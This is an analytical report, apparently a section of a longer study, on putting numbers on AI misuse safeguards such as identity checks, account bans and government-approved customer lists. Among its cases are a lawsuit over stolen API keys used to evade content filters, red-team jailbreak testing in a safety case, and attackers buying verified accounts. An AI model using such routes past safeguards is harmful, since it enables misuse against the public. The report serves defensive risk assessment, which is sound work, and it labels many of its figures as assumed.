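In its best-known case, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024. It alleged that they had stolen API keys from paying customers of its Azure OpenAI Service, written software that used the keys and got around the content filters, and sold access to others, who made harmful images. Even a perfect identity check at sign-up would have had a PFD of 1 against this route, because the keys belonged to genuine customers. Microsoft relied mainly on laws against computer intrusion, racketeering and similar offences, because the defendants had no contract of their own for the stolen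 accounts.

The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the group depended on. Members then began to blame one another, some in emails to Microsoft's lawyers. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

Microsoft filed the suit about five months after it discovered the stolen keys in July 2024. That was too late to stop the images that the group's customers had already made, but the suit may have prevented later ones by breaking up the service. It also showed other sellers that a false name doesn't always protect them, though nobody has measured this deterrent effect. A judgment from a Virginia court also matters less to someone in Iran than to someone in Britain.

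### When the government chooses the customers

In June 2026 the US government began to decide for itself who could use some AI models. After the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic took both offline for everyone. On 26 June the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer of the two, stayed offline. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol the same day to about 20 customers, all approved by the administration. OpenAI called this temporary and said it shouldn't become the long-term default.

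A short list of customers reduces risk even if the officials who draw it up have no special skill at vetting. If we again use an invented 1% yearly chance of a leak per organisation, 20 customers give an 18% chance of at least one leak in a year, less than half the figure for 50. But hospitals, small security firms and everyone else have to wait.

The benefit of restricting a model also depends on what people can use instead. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, and told reporters he had found no risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, didn't also present. If he is right, anyone who wanted to misuse Fable 5 could have done about as much harm with one of those models, so withdrawing it gained the public very little. His argument concerns Fable 5, so it doesn't settle whether the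 limits on the more powerful Mythos 5 were worthwhile.

*The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the government also had to approve the partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, citing a CNBC report based on two unnamed people. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. This matters for an audit because a company that takes part voluntarily can presumably leave, which would remove the control.

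#### The dispute over criteria

The approvals had little legal basis. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary process in which agencies examine powerful models for up to 30 days before release and help to choose "trusted partners" who get them early. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that officials were deciding company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight." In September, a coalition urged the president to make the confidential review framework public, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported that membership of the partner programme was highly sought after in corporate America and that people outside the administration were confused about it.

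One strength of government approval as a protection layer is that officials are more independent than a provider's sales team, because they don't earn money from each new customer. A company that lies to a federal agency also risks prosecution as well as a closed account. But outsiders can't check whether officials apply a standard consistently unless it is public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes this criticism of the trusted-partner status, which it says has no established criteria. It also objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for which models need review and decides which ones meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

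The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models independently. These centres already have defence contracts and secure buildings, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. The standards agency NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does.

Published criteria could help impostors prepare, so the government could publish what a partner has to prove but keep secret how it detects false claims. NIST already does something similar for federal identity checks, publishing the error limits but not the details of its hardest test attacks. A rejected company could then see which requirement it had missed. To work out a PFD, an auditor would still need to know how many unsuitable applicants had been approved, and the public proposals don't include a way to count them.

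## Risk models and safety cases that put numbers on these measures

Nobody has published a count of the unsuitable applicants who get through, so an analyst has to calculate a figure from other quantities, such as the time it takes to replace a banned account. The result is a predicted value, the third of the four ways to support a probability of failure on demand (PFD), and it is only as reliable as those quantities.

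### Bans and identity checks in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) wrote one for a hypothetical AI developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. The attacker is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer must show that the expected harm from such attackers stays below a set threshold.

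The developer trains the model to refuse, filters requests and answers, and pays people who report *jailbreaks*, which are tricks that make a model answer forbidden requests. A user who keeps making suspicious requests gets a suspension, then a warning, then a ban. A know-your-customer (KYC) check makes it harder for a banned user to open a new account.

Testing works in four steps:

1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests.
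2. A *red team*, people paid to defeat the safeguards, tries to get the requests answered, and the developer records how long this takes. Nobody really loses an account in this main test, because constant bans would leave less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results erratic. The developer tells red-team members when they would have been banned and adds time to their score.
3. A second red team finds out how much time to add, by looking for ways past the KYC check. Experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the testers can't use.
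4. The developer feeds the total times into an *uplift model*, which estimates how much more harm happens with the assistant than without it.

Bans and KYC checks therefore never get separate failure probabilities. The KYC check matters only because it increases the time a user loses to each ban, so one number covers both and the developer can't count them twice. This agrees with Primatech's rule for common-cause failures.

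The example is hypothetical and gives no figure for the hours lost to a ban. Clymer and colleagues also think the developer needs to run the second test only once for each set of KYC measures. That looks too optimistic, because forgery tools improve and the price of a verified account can fall while the check stays the same.

### What a ban costs the attacker

The uplift model calculates

risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

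The average is over novices who persist for different lengths of time. To work it out, the developer needs estimates of how long novices keep trying, how their chance of success grows with time (with and without an unguarded assistant), and how many harmful requests they would make per day. If they would make *Q* requests a day to an unguarded assistant, and getting past the safeguards for *r* requests takes an extra time *E*(*r*), then

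chance of success with safeguards after *r* ÷ *Q* + *E*(*r*) days = chance without safeguards after *r* ÷ *Q* days

The safeguards, in other words, don't block anybody outright. They make the same progress take longer, and some people give up first.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows the effect of a ban. Suppose a project needs 300 requests at three a day, or 100 working days, and fails if the novice stops early. The provider bans an account after 20 harmful requests, so the project uses 15 accounts. Suppose the chance of a novice persisting for *t* working days is e^(−*t* ÷ 60).

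| Time to get each account | Working days added | Chance of reaching the end | Reduction due to bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.3 | 18.8% | 0.5% |
| 8 hours | 15 | 14.7% | 22% |
| 74 hours | 139 | 1.9% | 90% |

Without an identity check, the bans provide almost no protection here. If passing the check takes the novice a full working day for each new account, the bans have a PFD of 0.78. The PFD would reach 0.1 only if each new account took more than nine working days to get.

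The novice can spend money instead of time, though. If verified accounts cost $50 each, 15 cost $750, which is well within the novice's budget, and buying them takes hardly any time. Clymer and colleagues allow for this by giving the red team cash and access to black markets. But where buying an account is illegal, an expert has to guess how long it would take.

### Which assumptions are conservative

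An assumption is conservative if it makes the risk look higher than it is. Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model. They admit that some are false, but they believe a developer can make all of them conservative. Access controls put each of the six under strain:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Causing large-scale harm takes a novice at least two weeks | Some network break-ins have taken three hours |
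| Attempts are spread evenly over the year | A published way past the identity check could bring a wave of them |
| Attempts are independent | Many attackers can buy from the same seller of accounts |
| The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes | It could also let novices try something they could never have done alone |
| Novices make the same requests as they would to an unguarded assistant | They could make fewer requests to avoid a ban |
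| Novices gain nothing from extra requests in a day | Someone with twenty accounts might work faster |

Other choices are conservative. The red team is more skilled than a typical novice and can start with whichever requests are easiest. The model also leaves out the fear of being identified, which would make some people give up sooner. But the evidence Clymer and colleagues offer for the six assumptions and the accompanying estimates is "expert assessment". Expert judgement, even when used in an equation, is the weakest of the four ways to support a PFD.

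The safety case also uses access restriction as an emergency measure. In a simulation, a new jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards, and the risk takes three months to cross the threshold. The developer has promised to respond within one month, if necessary by cutting off access. This satisfies the plant rule that a response should use no more than half the available time. However, the three months come from example settings, and Clymer and colleagues leave threats that develop within days as an open problem.

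The argument covers only novices, so a developer could complete it perfectly and still not know how its bans work against organised criminals or a state.

### Risk models that assume the attacker has access

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published two linked papers on misuse in December 2025. In the first, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate risk much as LOPA does, by multiplying a frequency, a probability and a harm. They split the frequency into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes per year, and they split the probability into the steps of an attack. Experts then estimate how these values change with a more capable AI model. A typical question is how likely a crime group "with full access to this LLM" would be to develop a certain type of malware. (An LLM is a large language model.)

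Assuming "full access" leaves access controls out of the calculation. The second paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), also leaves them out. It models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It assumes that all the attackers can use all of the AI system's capabilities, because they either got around a closed model's safeguards or modified an open model. In LOPA terms, this assumption gives every safeguard on the model a PFD of 1.

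Murray and colleagues explain that they could multiply by one more factor, the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access, but left it out because even the best models remain open to jailbreaks, so determined attackers can reach most capabilities. This simplification is reasonable for a professional ransomware crew. It is less reasonable for the amateurs in the phishing scenario, some of whom might stop when a website asks for their passport.

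Each of the nine scenarios has a single class of attacker, so the analyst could easily give the missing factor a separate value in each and avoid the error of pooling novices with experts. Double counting would be harder to avoid, because an identity check can reduce both the number of people who try and the share who succeed. Murray and colleagues acknowledge in the method paper that they don't measure how those two quantities move together.

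A later model does include access. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, multiply the harm that AI adds by an *exposure scalar*, *s*:

added harm with restricted access = *s* × added harm with public access

The scalar *s* is 1 for a model that anyone can use through an API and less than 1 if the provider restricts access. It can exceed 1 for a model that people can download, since they can remove its safeguards. This single number combines all the effects of a restriction, from deterrence to bans. The full version of the model allows a different *s* for each type of attack, which would help if different attackers favour different types.

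The values of *s* are the researchers' illustrative assumptions. Anterola and colleagues state that their evidence is weakest for this part, the effect of different release conditions, and that a mature version would need audited measurements of how safeguards perform. They decline to derive a threshold for biological weapons because there is too little evidence.

### What the companies' own documents prove

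In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence about AI companies' own safeguards in the safety frameworks of 12 companies, which describe how the companies manage catastrophic risks. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%.

Three of the criteria bear directly on access controls, which count as one kind of safeguard against misuse:

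| What the framework should contain | Best score |
|---|---|
| A measurable target for safeguards, such as a maximum jailbreak rate | 10% |
| Proof that the safeguards meet their target | 25% |
| Outside verification of that proof | 25% |

A score of 25% means that a company has partly addressed the point with little detail. Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reached 25% for proof. Only OpenAI and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, reached it for outside verification, and both kept the right to skip the verification.

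OpenAI scored much higher, at 75%, on describing in words what its safeguards should achieve. Its three aims are to restrict access to vetted users, resist jailbreaks and monitor use. The access aim has no number attached, so it can't be used as a PFD, and the GPT-Rosalind system card doesn't give a number either. Anthropic's cyber programme has no threshold to be judged against. Anterola and colleagues note that version 3.0 of Anthropic's scaling policy, from February 2026, dropped cyberattacks as a category.

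These scores rate what companies wrote down, and a company may have run good tests without publishing them. Stelling and colleagues also assessed an Anthropic policy from May 2025 that has since been replaced. They work at SaferAI, as does the team behind the two risk models, so it isn't surprising that they mark companies down for a lack of numbers. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework. Still, anyone can check whether a framework contains a measurable target, and all 12 companies did badly on that criterion.

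### A full calculation for one scenario

In this scenario, an attacker wants to use a cyber model, available only to approved users, to break into a medium-sized company and encrypt its data. Each company whose data the attacker encrypts with the model's help counts as one harmful completion. The provider's four measures are a usage policy, an identity check, a review of applicants for the approved tier, and account termination.

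In the table below, an input is "measured" if it comes from a real case of misuse of an AI provider's service, "borrowed" if it comes from another field or another model, and "assumed" if it is invented. "Groups" are organised criminals.

| Input | Value | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns per year | 90 by novices, 9 by groups, 1 by a state | Assumed |
| Chance of success with the model | Groups 0.11 | Borrowed from the SaferAI cyber report |
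| | Novices 0.01, state 0.5 | Assumed |
| Novices who use their own name | 0.3 | Assumed |
| Fake documents accepted per attempt | 0.138 | Borrowed from a US government test |
| Attempts each novice gets | 3 | Assumed |
| Groups that pass the identity check | 1 | Assumed |
| Unsuitable applicants approved | Groups 0.33 | Borrowed from the radioactive-licence test |
| | Novices 0.1 | Assumed |
| Average time to a ban | 10 days | Measured, one case |
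| Time a campaign needs | Groups 3 hours | Measured, one case |
| | Novices 20 days | Assumed |
| Campaigns the provider never notices | 0.2 | Assumed |
| Attackers with a supply of approved accounts | Novices 0.05, groups 0.5, state 1 | Assumed |

Of the 19 values, two are measured, three are borrowed and 14 are assumed. The 0.11 comes from a scenario in which a gang of about ten people, working without AI, attacks a small or medium-sized company. Murray and colleagues give the gang a 60% chance of getting in, 50% of running its code, 70% of gaining higher privileges, 65% of spreading through the network and 80% of deploying the ransomware. These multiply to 0.11. Any further steps that the gang nearly always completes would lower the figure somewhat.

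#### The three rules

Under the first rule, none of the four measures gets credit. The analyst multiplies the number of campaigns in each of the three classes by their chance of success and adds the results. Under the second rule, each measure gets a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1, as if it were an independent layer, so the analyst multiplies that total by 0.0001.

The third rule gives credit by attacker class. The usage policy gets none, because the 100 campaigns are the ones that people start with the policy already in force. The other three measures share a weakness: someone with a steady supply of stolen or bought approved accounts gets past all of them. If a share *c* of a class has such a supply, then

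combined PFD = *c* + (1 − *c*) × check × review × ban

For novices, the identity check has a PFD of 0.55, which combines the 30% who use their own names with the earlier figure of 36% for three independent attempts with fake documents. The review has a PFD of 0.1, and the ban has a PFD of 0.31, from the earlier formula for a 20-day campaign and a ten-day average response. Multiplying the three gives 0.017, and including the 5% with ready-made accounts raises the total to 0.066.

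For groups, the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 1 for the check, 0.33 for the review and 0.99 for the ban. The ban's PFD is that high because a three-hour break-in is nearly always over before anyone closes the account. The combined PFD for groups, including the half with ready-made accounts, is 0.66. For the state, the combined PFD is 1.

| Harmful completions per year | No credit | 0.1 for each measure | Credit by class |
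|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 0.90 | 0.00009 | 0.06 |
| Groups | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.66 |
| State | 0.50 | 0.00005 | 0.50 |
| Together | 2.39 | 0.00024 | 1.22 |

The second rule predicts one completion in about 4,200 years, and the third predicts more than one a year, a difference of a factor of about 5,000 for the same attackers. Bridges, Dowell and Massello reject a LOPA result below 1 in 10,000, but their rule of thumb wouldn't expose the mistake because the second rule's figure of 0.00024 is just above that limit.

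Under the third rule, the four measures together stop about half of the completions. They stop 93% of the novices' completions and none of the state's.

The table counts break-ins with the model's help, which isn't the same as harm prevented. The 0.11 describes a gang that has no AI, so a gang the provider turns away may well succeed anyway. If the restricted model gave gangs no extra help, keeping them away from it would prevent no harm. The uplift model of Clymer and colleagues correctly subtracts the risk that exists without the assistant.

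### Which input moves the answer most

The next table changes one input at a time. The number of campaigns and the groups' chance of success each vary by a factor of ten in either direction, which Bridges and colleagues give as the usual uncertainty in a LOPA factor. Probabilities are capped at 1. The range for the review is the 90% confidence interval from the licence test.

| Input | Range | Completions per year |
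|---|---|---|
| Campaigns by groups | 0.9 to 90 | 0.63 to 7.13 |
| Groups' chance of success | 0.011 to 1 | 0.63 to 6.53 |
| Campaigns by a state | 0.1 to 10 | 0.77 to 5.72 |
| Campaigns by novices | 9 to 900 | 1.16 to 1.75 |
| Groups with a supply of approved accounts | None to all | 0.88 to 1.55 |
| Groups that the review wrongly approves | 0.02 to 0.86 | 1.06 to 1.48 |
| Bans | One hour on average to no bans | 1.09 to 1.25 |
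| Identity check on novices | Perfect to useless | 1.20 to 1.23 |

The number of campaigns by organised groups affects the total most, and the provider doesn't control it. Its wide range is part of the reason, but halving the number also lowers the total by 27%, compared with 14% for halving the share of groups with ready-made accounts.

Of the things a provider can change, the supply of approved accounts has the largest effect on the total. Cutting the share of groups that have an approved account from 50% to 10%, which asking for a fresh selfie at login might achieve, would lower the total from 1.22 to 0.95. A perfect identity check on novices would lower it only to 1.20, even though document and face checks are the best-tested part of the system.

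The ranking changes if the question is what share of completions the four measures stop. They stop 49% when novices have a 1% chance of success, and would stop 26% if that chance were 0.1%. If a better model raised it to 10%, they would stop 83%, because far more of the danger would then come from people the measures can stop. The case for access controls therefore depends heavily on how much AI helps novices compared with professionals.

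Experts don't agree on whether AI helps weaker or stronger attackers more. The SaferAI cyber report estimated that the AI of October 2025 helped amateur phishing the most, but Murray and colleagues found no consistent pattern. Those estimates predate Anthropic's Mythos models, which could have changed how much AI helps both groups.

### Whether such numbers inform or mislead

Murray and colleagues defend numerical predictions mainly because such predictions can be shown to be wrong. If a model predicts that damage will rise tenfold and the yearly totals don't move, its makers know they have to revise it. A prediction that AI will "significantly" increase damage is consistent with almost any outcome. Numbers also let two experts find the exact step on which they disagree. Clymer and colleagues make a more modest case for their own calculation, which they call a toy model with highly uncertain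 inputs but consider generally more helpful than no model.

Much of the case against relying on these estimates comes from Murray and colleagues themselves. For the ransomware scenario, they asked both nine human experts and a set of simulated experts, which were AI models told to answer as, for instance, a malware analyst. The human experts predicted a much larger increase in risk than the simulated ones did, in places more than ten times as large. The other eight scenarios rely on simulated experts alone. For two of them, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies, the simulated experts' estimates implied that AI made attacks less harmful. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to how the AI models stated their uncertainty, which has nothing to do with cyberattacks. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

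Checking such estimates is difficult. In one trial, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a reviewer, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging evidence that an expert can spot planted errors, but the trial involved only one reviewer and did not show that the other nine probabilities were right. Estimates about access controls are harder to check than estimates about cyberattacks, because security firms count attacks but nobody outside the providers counts impostors.

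Making every input pessimistic doesn't solve the problem either. Clymer and colleagues worry that an overly conservative model will keep "crying wolf" and needlessly burden companies. In the scenario above, the no-credit rule gives 0.90 completions a year by novices, while the estimate by class is 0.06. A provider that took the higher figure literally might close a useful programme to small security firms to stop people its existing measures already stopped.

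The worked example supports both sides. A manager who saw only the figure of 0.00024 would be badly misled, and its two significant digits would make it look well founded. But the statement "four layers of protection, so the risk is very low" contains the same mistake, and nobody could find it there. When the inputs are written out, a critic can identify the assumption that the four measures fail independently and recalculate in a minute. The danger comes mostly from reporting the result without the table of inputs.

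A provider can also use such a table to decide what to measure next, as Murray and colleagues recommend. If people posing as an organised group covertly tested the review thirty times and it never failed, that would put its PFD at 0.1 or below and narrow the range of the total from 1.06–1.48 to about 1.06–1.10. Trying to buy approved accounts could narrow the range more, since varying that input alone moves the total between 0.88 and 1.55. It would also probably take less time than submitting thirty false applications.
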